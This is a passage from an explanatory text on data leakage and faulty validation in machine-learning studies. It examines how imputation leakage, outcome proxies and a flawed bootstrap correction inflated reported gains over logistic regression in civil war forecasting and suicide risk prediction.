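A model can test a theory of civil war without forecasting well. A researcher may leave out an input that predicts war but is of no theoretical interest, or keep one that adds nothing to accuracy because the model is meant to test it. As Kapoor and Narayanan note, nobody had optimised these logit models for prediction. A flexible model built to predict, with more inputs, should therefore have had an advantage even in a sound test.

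### Four claims of superior prediction

In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues tested a random forest with 90 inputs against three logit models. They fitted each logit model in an ordinary version and in two versions adapted to rare events or many inputs. In ten-fold cross-validation, the forest had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.77 for Fearon and Laitin's model, 0.82 for Collier and Hoeffler's and 0.80 for Hegre and Sambanis's. They also reported that, on newly collected data for years after 2000, the forest predicted nine of twenty onsets and the logit models predicted none.

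Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), in *Do the robot*, proposed a cycle in which researchers study a model's mistakes and then revise the model. They trained on earlier years and tested on the years after 1988. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for Muchlinski's random forest and 0.77 for Fearon and Laitin's logit model.

Yu Wang (not the Wang of the travel comparison) corrected some of Muchlinski's results and then reported even better ones. Gradient-boosted trees and AdaBoost both reached an AUC of 0.94. AdaBoost is an older boosting method that gives extra weight to training rows that earlier trees got wrong.

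Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) used civil war as a side example in an article about forecasting US Supreme Court rulings. They reported accuracy instead of AUC, and their AdaBoosted trees scored 99.0%.

Kapoor and Narayanan, whose survey of leakage across fields supplied the eight types listed earlier, checked claims like these. Their search found 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of them predicted civil war and tested on separate data, and 12 of those came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals for political science and international relations.

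The four failures are not independent, however, because a single flawed file affected three of the four papers. Muchlinski's team had released the file with its missing values already filled in, and Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused it.

### How filled-in values can carry the outcome

Poor countries and countries near war often publish few statistics, so conflict datasets have many gaps. Muchlinski's team filled them with estimates, a step called imputation, using rfImpute, a function in the R programming language. The function starts with a rough guess for each gap, such as the median, and grows a random forest that predicts the outcome. It then counts how often each pair of rows lands in the same leaf and replaces each guess with an average of the recorded values in other rows, giving the most weight to rows that often share a leaf with the incomplete one. It repeats this cycle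 several times.

The trees in that forest separate war from peace, so a row with a war onset tends to share leaves with other onsets and takes its filled-in values mainly from them. Running the function only on training rows would not harm a forecast, but Muchlinski's team ran it on the training and test rows together, with the test outcomes included.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect. The single input is agricultural exports as a share of GDP, and the imputation is simplified to an average of training rows. In the fifth column, the average covers only training rows with the same outcome as the incomplete row. In the last column, it covers all training rows regardless of outcome.

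| Country-year | Role | War starts? | Recorded share | Filled in using the outcome | Filled in without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1975 | Training | Yes | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| B, 1982 | Training | No | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| C, 1990 | Training | No | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| D, 2003 | Test | Yes | Missing | 12% | 8% |
| E, 2005 | Test | No | Missing | 6% | 8% |

A model trained on A, B and C associates a high share with war. If the analyst used the outcome to fill the gaps for D and E, the model classifies both correctly. But the filled-in values contain no information about the countries' economies, and the model would still get a perfect score if D's true share was 4% and E's was 11%. A real forecaster could not have produced the 12% for D without knowing that a war was about to start there. In the last column both countries have 8%, so no model can distinguish them.

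Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University point out in the longer preprint of their study that imputing all rows together is ordinary practice when the aim is to explain past events. The analyst then wants good estimates of the weights and has no test set to protect. In prediction, imputation is part of the model and, like the rest of training, must use only the training data. The error is therefore easy to make in a field that has recently moved from explaining wars to predicting them.

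The damage grows with the number of missing values. In the new test data that Muchlinski's team collected, over 95% of the values were missing and were filled in by imputation, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no recorded value in any row. Their article does not mention this.

Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect in a simulation with one input, called GDP. They drew it from a bell curve centred on 0 for 1,000 peaceful cases and on 1 for 1,000 onsets. The curves overlap, so even the best possible rule classifies only about 69% of cases correctly. They then deleted a growing share of the values, from none to 95%, filled the gaps with rfImpute on training and test data together, and tested a random forest. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times. Accuracy rose as more data went missing, whereas a valid test would give an accuracy close to 50% with 95% of the values gone, since most rows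 would contain no information.

### Why trees gained more than the logit models

In the invented table, a logit model would benefit from the leak as much as a tree would, because a single threshold separates the two filled-in values. The real filled-in values were distributed in a way that suited trees. The Princeton University preprint shows this for the share of agricultural exports, which was the most important input in Muchlinski's forest and had about half of its values missing. The recorded values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the values filled in by rfImpute did not overlap at all. In the test data, the peaceful rows clustered in a narrow band, close to a similar band in the training data, while the rows with an onset were spread almost evenly.

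A tree can isolate such a band with two splits, one at each edge. A logit model's predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the share grows. Suppose all the peaceful rows have a share of about 6%, and four onsets have shares of 2%, 4%, 8% and 12%. A tree that isolates the band ranks every onset above every peaceful row, for an AUC of 1. A logit model ranks two onsets above the peaceful rows and two below them, whether its weight is positive or negative, for an AUC of 0.5.

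### The corrected comparisons

To correct Muchlinski's test, Kapoor and Narayanan switched to mice, an R package that can learn to fill gaps from the training rows alone. They couldn't run rfImpute separately on the test rows because it needs some recorded values of every input. For the other two papers, they went back to the original Hegre and Sambanis data, in which 17.4% of values are missing, and ran rfImpute on the training and test rows separately. The table shows the AUCs.

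| Test | Model | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, new data after 2000 | Logit, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| | Logit, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| | Logit, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, years after 1988 | Logit, Fearon and Laitin | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| | Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.73 |
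| | Random forest, Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Wang, cross-validation | Logit, Fearon and Laitin | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | Logit, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | Logit, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| | Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| | AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In Wang's comparison, the best flexible model's lead over the best logit model fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other two comparisons, the best logit model scored 0.04 higher than the best forest.

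The errors in the last two comparisons inflated almost only the flexible models. Their AUCs fell by 0.12 to 0.16 after the correction, while three of the four logit results rose slightly and the fourth fell by 0.06. Colaresi and Mahmood's published gap of 0.14 is therefore the sum of a corrected gap of −0.04 and a difference in inflation of 0.18. In Muchlinski's test, the logit models' scores also fell sharply, because the imputation supplied nearly every test value and even a model with one weight per input could exploit that.

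Muchlinski's corrected figures are a poor guide to how well anyone can forecast civil war. A test set missing 95% of its values is unsuitable for that purpose however the analyst fills the gaps, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't endorse its use. The mice package also produced some odd values, such as different amounts of rough terrain for the same country in different years. The published logit scores are unstable as well. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the test with the error left in, the best logit model scored 0.83 instead of 0.90, and the forest scored 0.95 instead of 0.94.

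The corrected scores for the other two papers may still be slightly too high. Kapoor and Narayanan call them a possible upper bound, because they filled in missing values for the test rows as a batch, while a real forecaster may get cases one at a time. The rfImpute function also requires the outcome, so even a separate run on the test rows lets their outcomes influence their inputs. If that leak still favours trees, the flexible models' true results would be worse than the table suggests.

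Wang's cross-validation also mixed the years, so a model could train on the 1990s and be tested on the 1970s. Kapoor and Narayanan kept this mixing in their main correction so that both versions would cover the same wars, and the flexible models held a small lead. When they instead trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, the flexible models fell slightly behind Hegre and Sambanis's logit model, which scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for AdaBoost, 0.75 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.73 for the random forest.

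### Proxies for war in the fourth paper

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen used Fearon and Laitin's dataset, which has far more columns than Fearon and Laitin put in their model. Several of the extra columns are other researchers' records of the same wars. Three count the wars in progress according to other lists, and others mark the year a war began. With these columns as inputs, a model can predict the outcome from records of the outcome itself.

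Some proxies are less obvious, such as the column for a war's estimated duration, which is empty unless a war began that year. Kaufman's team replaced missing values with zeros, so any other number in that column means that a war began. The columns for the rebels' aim and for whether the war was ethnic work the same way. Income per head, population and the democracy score are legitimate inputs in principle, but a war can change all of them within the year. Fearon and Laitin had avoided this problem by using the previous year's values. Kapoor and Narayanan did the same in their correction and also removed the direct proxies.

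| Model | Published accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoosted trees | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Random forest | 98.9% | 95.9% |
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Lasso | 86.2% | 97.5% |
| Always predict peace | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Repeat last year's outcome | Not reported | 97.5% |

The proxies raised the scores of AdaBoosted trees and logistic regression by about the same amount, so the gap between them only changed from 0.3 points to 0.2. Leakage from the obvious proxies described earlier also had little effect on the gap between models.

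Two other faults made the trees look better than they were. One involved the lasso, a regression with a penalty that can shrink weights to exactly zero. Kaufman's team chose the penalty in a way that set every weight to zero, so the lasso predicted peace every time. With a standard choice of penalty, it had the highest accuracy of all the models, and a gap of almost 13 points disappeared.

Always predicting peace was also too easy to beat, because the outcome in this paper was whether a war was under way. The text switches between "onset" and "incidence" without a clear definition, according to the Princeton University preprint, but the data contain 918 war years among 6,610 rows, far too many for onsets. A rule that repeats last year's outcome gets 97.5% of the rows right, and none of the corrected models did better. The rule is wrong in about 165 rows, the years when a war started or ended.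 It can never predict an onset, so a model with the same accuracy may be of no use for early warning.

Kapoor and Narayanan tested the other doubtful choices separately. Imputing the missing values instead of replacing them with zeros made little difference, as did choosing the cut-off between "war" and "peace" on the training data. When tested only on later years, the best models and the rule that repeats last year's outcome both scored 96.6%.

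### The earlier critiques and the reply

Muchlinski's paper had already drawn two independent critiques, which *Political Analysis* received in 2017 and published with a reply at the end of 2018. The critics found several serious errors, but not the leak through imputation.

Wang noticed that Muchlinski's team reported an AUC of 0.91 for the random forest, but the area under their plotted curve was 0.97. They had drawn the curve from a model trained on the whole dataset and scored on the same rows. When Wang redrew the plots from cross-validated predictions, the forest missed a substantial number of wars that it had appeared to predict.

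In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) argued that Muchlinski's team had used one round of cross-validation both to tune a model and to estimate its error on new data, and had then reported scores from the training data. They found the term "cross-validation" in 42 articles from three leading political science journals, with four different meanings, including these two.

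They showed the consequences with artificial data in which 90 random inputs had no connection to an outcome that occurred 5% of the time. Correct validation procedures gave scores close to chance. Discarding negative cases to balance the data before splitting it into folds gave scores well above chance, because the test folds no longer had the real mix of outcomes. Tuning a model on balanced data and scoring it on its own training rows inflated the scores even more.

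Neunhoeffer and Sternberg measured performance on the civil war data with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted onsets that are correct, and recall is the share of actual onsets that the model predicts. A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive cases, here about 0.02. The random forest scored 0.43 under the faulty procedure, but only 0.07 when they trained it on data from 1945 to 1989 and tested it on data from 1990 to 2000.

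When events are rare, a model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. In Wang's cross-validation, the forest had an AUC of 0.91 but a PR-AUC of only 0.14. Suppose a model catches 80% of the 116 onsets and raises a false alarm in 15% of the roughly 7,000 peaceful country-years. It would then give 93 correct warnings and more than 1,000 false ones.

The critics' most damaging finding, reported by Wang and by Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, was that the posted code never applied the forest to the new test data from after 2000. It drew 737 of the model's predictions for the old data at random and compared them with the new outcomes. The published materials therefore did not support the claim that the forest had predicted nine of twenty onsets.

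In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2018), the original team conceded that two figures were wrong. They also said that one member had posted the wrong code and data for the new test and had later lost parts of the originals. They insisted that they had run a genuine test, and said that a version rebuilt from scratch gave very similar results.

They disputed the rest. They considered the forest's many false alarms acceptable because it caught wars that the logit models missed by predicting peace everywhere. They thought 1989 was a bad place to split the data because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. They also wrote that Wang's replication and Colaresi and Mahmood's paper supported their conclusion, and ended with "we stand by our findings".

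The objection to the year 1989 is reasonable, although a forecaster can't choose to avoid historical breaks. The appeal to other papers turned out to be weak, because both used the imputed file from Muchlinski's own team. Kapoor and Narayanan found the imputation error in both the original and the revised code. Wang had corrected one error, but his own, higher scores depended on another.

None of the errors that Kapoor and Narayanan found were visible from the text of the papers. Gill (2018), the journal's editor, writes in *Adventures in Replication* that his staff had replicated the analysis in-house without discovering the errors. That kind of replication confirms that the code produces the printed numbers, which it does even when there is data leakage.

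### How little a few onsets can show

Even a test without leakage may contain too few wars to show which of two models predicts better. Kapoor and Narayanan found no leakage in a paper by Blair and Sambanis (2020), but use it to illustrate this problem. Blair and Sambanis propose an "escalation" model, with inputs chosen from theories of how conflicts grow, and report that it predicts onsets better than several other models. Their test data have 15,744 rows but only 11 onsets.

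The escalation model had an AUC of 0.85 for forecasts one month ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the test rows, with replacement, and recalculating the AUC. The 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. The intervals for the four rival models were almost the same, starting between 0.62 and 0.65 and ending between 0.93 and 0.95. Direct tests of the escalation model's lead gave p-values from 0.14 to 0.34, so none of the differences was statistically significant. The results for forecasts six months ahead were no clearer.

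The interval is so wide because the AUC is an average over only 11 onsets, based on where the model ranks each one. Ranking one of them last instead of first would lower the AUC by 0.09, three times the escalation model's lead over one of its main rivals. Adding thousands of peaceful rows would not narrow the interval much.

The result also depended on Blair and Sambanis's choice to calculate the AUC from a smoothed curve, which assumes that the model's scores follow bell curves for both war and peace. With so few onsets, smoothing the curve can change which model scores higher. According to the Princeton University preprint, Beger and colleagues (2021) pointed out that using the unsmoothed curve completely changes the original findings. Blair and Sambanis published a rebuttal.

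The corrected comparisons above are also uncertain. Colaresi and Mahmood's test data contain 29 onsets, and by a standard approximation, an AUC near 0.77 then has a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction. The margin for a difference between two models on the same wars is usually smaller, but a gap of 0.04 could still easily be due to chance. The corrected results therefore remove the evidence that flexible models are much better, but they do not prove that logit models are better or that the two are equally good. Of the 12 papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined, nine gave no measure of uncertainty for their comparisons.

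### Newer data and newer models

The corrected comparisons mostly use yearly statistics that change slowly, such as income and terrain. Flexible models might have a larger advantage with richer data. Mueller and Rauh train a random forest on the topics of newspaper articles and each country's history of conflict. They focus on what they call the hard problem, predicting violence in countries without a recent history of it. The trees in their forest first split on conflict history and use the news topics further down, so the relationship between news and risk can differ between a country that has just emerged from war and one long at peace. A logit model without interaction terms would miss this difference, so it is plausible that the forest offers a real gain. Testing this would require a logit baseline with the same news and history.

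Recent work mostly compares complex models with one another. The thesis *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025) evaluates XGBoost, AutoGluon (software that trains and combines many models automatically) and TabPFN (a neural network trained in advance for data in tables) on public conflict data from 1989 to 2024. Their PR-AUC matches or slightly exceeds that of existing closed-source forecasting systems. This is good news for researchers who want open forecasts, but it does not show whether the complexity is necessary. That would require comparing these models, on the same countries and months, with a well-tuned logit model and, where the target is ongoing violence, with a rule that repeats the latest observation.

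## Suicide risk: a bootstrap correction that fails for random forests

Research on suicide and self-injury has also reported large gains from machine learning. For *Model Complexity Improves the Prediction of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury*, Fox, Huang and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,021 adults from online forums about suicide and mental health and asked them 3, 14 and 28 days later whether they had injured themselves without intending to die. A random forest predicted the answers with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for a multiple logistic regression that used the same 39 inputs. The team concluded that self-injury depends on complex combinations of factors, which a weighted sum can't represent.

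In the travel and civil war studies, information leaked between training and test rows. Fox and colleagues had no separate test rows. They scored both models on the same people whose data had trained them, then subtracted an estimate of how much this inflated each score. This method, the optimism-corrected bootstrap, has worked well for logistic regression. For a model that memorises its training rows, it fails to remove almost two thirds of the inflation.

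The method was already familiar in this field. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017), in *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning*, reported an AUC of 0.84 for patients in a large medical database. Fox and colleagues cite that study as a precedent for their validation. Jacobucci, Littlefield and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, pointed out that many of the studies in which machine learning beat linear models had also paired a random forest with this correction.

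### How the correction works

A model's apparent score is its score on its own training data. Its optimism is the amount by which that score exceeds its score on new cases from the same population. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, describe the most common version of the correction, which they attribute to the statistician Frank Harrell:

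1. Fit the model on all n rows and compute its apparent score.
2. Draw n rows at random from the data with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. This is a bootstrap sample.
3. Fit a new model on the bootstrap sample, repeating any selection of inputs or tuning.
4. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original data, and subtract the second score from the first.
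5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the differences. The average is the estimated optimism.
6. Subtract the estimated optimism from the apparent score.

If S(m, D) is the score of model m on data D, m₀ is the model fitted on the original data D₀, and m₁ to m_B are the models fitted on the bootstrap samples D₁ to D_B, then

corrected score = S(m₀, D₀) − (1/B) × Σ [S(m_b, D_b) − S(m_b, D₀)]

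Fox and colleagues chose the bootstrap correction because it lets every row contribute to the final model, and they considered their sample small for machine learning.

The bootstrap correction is based on the idea that a bootstrap sample relates to the original data roughly as the original data relate to the population. This is a good approximation for logistic regression with many more rows than weights. When a model with k weights and about the right form is fitted on n rows, the weights adapt slightly to the noise in those rows. Compared with the best possible weights, the fitted weights give a log loss about k/(2n) lower on the training rows and about k/(2n) higher on new cases. The optimism is therefore about k/n, or 0.01 for 20 weights and 2,000 rows.

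The same gap appears when a model is fitted on a bootstrap sample and tested on the original data. Its log loss is about k/(2n) lower than the original model's on the bootstrap sample and about k/(2n) higher on the original data. The difference is again k/n, so the bootstrap estimates the optimism correctly. Many rows appear in both datasets, but this does little harm because no single row has much influence on the weights.

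Iba and colleagues give an example with 2,188 heart-attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. A logistic regression with 8 inputs had an apparent AUC of 0.819, and one with 17 inputs had 0.832. The correction lowered these to 0.810 and 0.811, removing nearly all of the larger model's apparent advantage. In their simulations, the correction worked well when there were roughly ten or more events (here, deaths) per input. With fewer events it was biased, and the direction and size of the bias varied. They tested only regression models.

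Even logistic regression can have too many weights for this method. In *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, Park and Lee (2026) proved that when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of patients, the correction can stay biased however many bootstrap samples the analyst draws. One reason is that a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct patients than the original data, so the refitted model has more inputs per distinct patient and overfits differently. In the limiting case where the inputs have almost no predictive value and are few relative to the number of patients, the correction leaves about 29% of the optimism in the AUC.

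### Coin flips with 82% accuracy

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, each with a unique combination of inputs, and a coin flip decides every outcome. No model can predict new cases with more than 50% accuracy. A forest of full-grown trees can still reproduce the training outcomes, so its apparent accuracy is 100%.

Each draw for the bootstrap sample misses a given row with probability 0.999. All 1,000 draws miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368, so the sample contains about 632 of the original rows. A forest trained on the sample gets those 632 rows right from memory when the analyst scores it on the original data. It guesses the other 368 and gets half of them right:

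0.632 × 1 + 0.368 × 0.5 = 0.816

The forest's accuracy on the bootstrap sample is 1.00, so the estimated optimism is 1.00 − 0.816 = 0.184. Subtracting this from the apparent accuracy gives a "corrected" accuracy of 0.816, although the true accuracy is 0.5. More bootstrap samples would not help, because each contains about the same share of the original rows. A logistic regression with a few inputs would have a corrected accuracy close to 0.5 on the same data, so the study would report a gap of more than 30 percentage points between two models with no predictive value.

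If a memorising model has accuracy *a* on new cases, its corrected accuracy is 0.632 + 0.368*a*. The remaining inflation is 0.632 × (1 − *a*), which is 32 points if *a* is 50% and 6 points if *a* is 90%. The false gain is therefore larger for outcomes that are harder to predict, and suicide and self-injury are very hard to predict.

An AUC can be even further off, because a forest's predictions are graded. With coin-flip outcomes, the memorised positive rows tend to score above the rows left out of the bootstrap sample, and the memorised negative rows below them. The forest can then misrank only pairs in which both rows were left out. These make up 0.368² = 13.5% of all pairs, and the forest ranks half of them wrongly, so the corrected AUC is about 0.93. Real forests separate the rows less cleanly, so this is roughly an upper limit for pure noise.

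A forest that memorises its training data can still predict well. Barreñada and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that forests often have near-perfect training AUCs with little effect on their test AUCs. The correction fails because it starts from the near-perfect training AUC.

The simplest alternative use of the same bootstrap samples is to score each model only on the rows missing from its sample. The .632 estimator adds 36.8% of the apparent score to 63.2% of the score on the missing rows. The .632+ estimator gives the score on the missing rows more weight as overfitting increases. The table shows the results of all these methods for a model that completely memorises its training rows, where a random guess is 50% accurate.

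| Estimate | True accuracy 0.50 | True accuracy 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimism-corrected bootstrap | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| .632 estimator | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| .632+ estimator | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Missing rows only | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The .632+ estimator gives the correct figure when the outcomes are coin flips, but it still overestimates the performance of a model with some real predictive ability. Scoring each bootstrap model only on the rows missing from its sample avoids this problem, though it can slightly underestimate the performance of a model trained on the full data, because each bootstrap model learns from fewer distinct rows.

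The error may have been hard to spot because Fox and colleagues call the score on the original data "out of bag" performance, a term that normally refers only to rows left out of the bootstrap sample. But according to their description, they applied each new model to the original data, which includes the rows that trained it.

### The same people, validated in two ways

Three members of the Fox team later directly compared the two kinds of validation. In *The Differences Between Individuals Engaging in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Suicide Attempt*, Huang, Ribeiro and Franklin (2020) tried to distinguish 635 people who had attempted suicide from 319 who had injured themselves but never attempted suicide, using 33 inputs. They validated the same kinds of model with both ten-fold cross-validation and the optimism-corrected bootstrap. The table shows the AUCs with 95% intervals.

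| Model | Ten-fold cross-validation | Optimism-corrected bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.73 (0.63–0.82) | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) |
| Random forest | 0.72 (0.63–0.82) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) |

The random forest had no advantage under cross-validation. The bootstrap gave it a lead of 0.16 with a narrow interval, which could easily give readers false confidence because the interval reflects random variation between samples but not the method's bias.

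In a smaller analysis, Huang and colleagues limited the group who had attempted suicide to the 52 people with no history of other self-injury. With fewer than two such people per input, the correction became unreliable for logistic regression too. Logistic regression's AUC was 0.70 under cross-validation and 0.76 under the bootstrap, while the random forest's was 0.74 and 0.84.

The formula from the coin-flip example closely predicts the forest's full-sample result. An AUC computed from yes-or-no predictions equals the average of sensitivity (the share of positive cases identified) and specificity (the share of negative cases identified), and the forest's published AUCs in both papers match that average. The formula applies to such an AUC just as it does to accuracy. With the cross-validated 0.72, it gives 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.72 = 0.90, compared with the published 0.89.

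If the random forest of Fox and colleagues memorised its training rows completely, we can run the formula backwards to get a rough estimate of how it would have performed on new people.

| Time after first survey | Logistic regression, published AUC | Random forest, published AUC | Random forest, implied AUC for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 14 days | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
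| 28 days | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

These estimates are no substitute for a rerun on the original data, but they leave little of the reported gap. Fox and colleagues reported that the forest identified 76% of the people who injured themselves within three days. By the calculation used for these estimates, it would identify only about 35% of such people in a new sample.

The inflated scores also affected conclusions about the causes of self-injury. When Fox and colleagues removed the most important input, the number of recent self-cutting episodes, the forest's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. They took this as a sign that many different combinations of factors can lead to self-injury. But a forest that memorises its sample would show the same small drop whatever the causes, because the remaining 38 inputs still distinguish almost every person in the sample. When Huang and colleagues removed the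 five most important inputs, the AUC under the bootstrap fell from 0.89 to 0.84. According to the formula, this corresponds to a fall from about 0.70 to 0.57 on new people, so those five inputs may have supplied most of the forest's real predictive power.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the bootstrap might not remove enough overfitting, and recommended using more than one kind of validation. They also defended the method, partly because Walsh and colleagues' model had generalised well to new samples. That result is good evidence for the model, but it does not validate the correction, because a forest can be useful for new patients even if its published score and its published lead over logistic regression are much too high.

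Jacobucci and colleagues tested flexible models with the optimism-corrected bootstrap in a simulation and on empirical data. In both, the method greatly inflated the models' estimated performance. When they used proper validation, they found no advantage for machine learning over linear models.

### A check against later patients

Cross-validation only estimates a model's performance, as the bootstrap correction does, so a stronger check compares both estimates with the model's performance on later data. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, using records from seven American health systems. They trained random forests to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit on 9,610,318 visits from 2009 to 2014, then tested them on 3,754,137 visits from 2015 to 2017.

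The team trained one forest on every visit from the earlier period and estimated its performance by five-fold cross-validation and by the optimism-corrected bootstrap with 500 samples. They trained a second forest on the visits of a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half. The bootstrap sampled patients rather than visits, so all of a patient's visits entered a sample together.

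| Forest | Method | Estimated AUC | AUC on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients | Held-out test set | 0.846 (0.817–0.870) | 0.814 (0.771–0.851) |
| All patients | Cross-validation | 0.832 (0.812–0.851) | 0.811 (0.768–0.849) |
| All patients | Optimism-corrected bootstrap | 0.878 (0.861–0.890) | 0.811 (0.768–0.849) |

The bootstrap estimate was 0.067 too high, and its interval does not overlap the one for the later visits. Changes in the patients and their care may explain some of this error. For example, the share of visits by patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, rose from 4% to 11%. But the cross-validation estimate was only 0.021 too high despite the same changes.

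A health system that relied on the bootstrap would have expected the 10% of visits flagged as riskiest to include 63% of the visits followed by suicide. The actual figure was 53%, close to the cross-validation estimate of 51%. The bootstrap would also have suggested that training on all the patients produced a better forest, with an AUC of 0.878 against 0.846 for the forest trained on half of them. On later visits, the two forests performed almost equally well.

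Unlike the forest in the coin-flip example, these forests could not memorise single visits. Coley and colleagues tried minimum leaf sizes from 50,000 to 500,000 visits for the larger forest. But suicide followed only 24 of every 100,000 visits, so a leaf of 50,000 visits would contain about 12 cases on average. Because the algorithm chooses among more than a hundred inputs at successive splits, it can still adapt to where those few cases happen to fall, as it can in a small dataset. This may explain why the inflation was real but much smaller than in the study by Huang and colleagues.

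Coley and colleagues suspect that the correction failed because the bootstrap samples overlap with the original data, but their study can't separate the effect of the overlap from those of the rare outcome, the number of inputs and the type of model. It covers one dataset and one kind of flexible model. It also didn't compare the forest with logistic regression, so it provides evidence about the validation method but not about the gap between the forest and a simpler model. Liao (2020) studied largely the same problem in an earlier thesis, *Comparing Internal Validation Methods for a Random Forest Prediction Model*, and found that both an exact and an approximate version of the correction overestimated later performance.

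Researchers still use the correction with forests. *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification* (2026), a study of breathing failure in newborns, applied it with 500 bootstrap samples to a random forest. It also used cross-validation and compared the forest with logistic regression on a separate test set, so that comparison does not depend on the correction.

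### The advantage that remains

The largest comparison with sound validation found a small advantage for flexible models. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people and kept all of each person's visits in either the training set or the test set. The baseline was an existing logistic regression with about 100 inputs. The newer models could use about 1,500 inputs, including the timing and frequency of past diagnoses and prescriptions. The table shows the results for suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit.

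| Model | AUC | Share of attempts among the riskiest 1% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Existing logistic regression, about 100 inputs | 0.848 | 16.0% |
| Logistic regression, detailed inputs | 0.850 | 18.1% |
| Random forest, detailed inputs | 0.846 | 17.2% |
| Neural network, detailed inputs | 0.853 | 17.2% |
| All three newer models combined | 0.858 | 18.2% |

The combined model's AUC was 0.010 higher than that of the existing logistic regression, and the difference ranged from 0.006 to 0.020 across the study's outcomes and settings. With so many visits, a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. In the riskiest 1%, however, a logistic regression with the same inputs as the combined model did almost as well, so nearly all of the improvement came from the additional inputs.

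The flexible models had a clearer advantage in the accuracy of their highest predicted risks. For the riskiest 1% of mental health visits, the logistic regression with detailed inputs predicted an average risk of 16.0%, but only 10.4% were followed by an attempt. The random forest predicted 10.9%, and the observed rate was 11.1%. This matters to a clinic that acts on the predicted probability itself, although rescaling the logistic model's predictions could probably correct much of its error.

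Other researchers report larger benefits. *Artificial intelligence and suicide prevention* (2022), a review of 17 studies, describes three Canadian studies in which neural networks and boosted trees seemed to improve significantly on logistic regression. The kind of data may also matter. In *Comparing Machine Learning and General Linear Models for Classifying Suicidal Behavior*, the Military Suicide Research Consortium summarises a study of about 6,000 people in which three machine-learning methods did no better than a traditional model on answers to psychological questionnaires. It adds that machine learning has done better on health records and social media, which can have far more inputs than people. That is plausible, since a questionnaire score already condenses many answers into one number. However, an unpenalised regression is a weak baseline for data with so many inputs.

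A more recent Swedish study leaves the question open for young people. O'Reilly, Fazel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning for Predicting Youth Suicidal Behavior Up to One Year*, followed 34,528 patients aged 9 to 18 after contact with specialist mental health care. They predicted suicide, or a suicide attempt that led to a hospital stay, between 6 and 12 months after treatment ended. They had expected the machine-learning models to outperform standard logistic regression. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.82), and a random forest had 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86). The team acknowledges that the study, with only 284 events, was too small to detect a difference between the two. The result is compatible with no advantage for the forest, but also with an advantage of several hundredths, larger than any Shortreed and colleagues found.

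*The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (2024) reviewed 104 studies of suicidal thoughts and behaviours and found a mean AUC of 0.807 among the 84 that reported one. That average combines results for different outcomes and populations, and it does not measure improvement over a baseline.

A review of 53 studies, published in *PLOS Medicine* in September 2025, was much less favourable. Scimex (2025), an Australian science news service, summarises it in *Algorithms aren't very good at identifying people at high risk of suicide*. According to the summary, more than half of the people who later sought care for self-harm or died by suicide had been classified by the algorithms as low risk. Of those classified as high risk, 6% died by suicide and fewer than 20% returned to health services for self-harm. The reviewers judged the algorithms no better than traditional risk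 scales, which score a patient on a short list of questions or known risk factors. They also rated most of the studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

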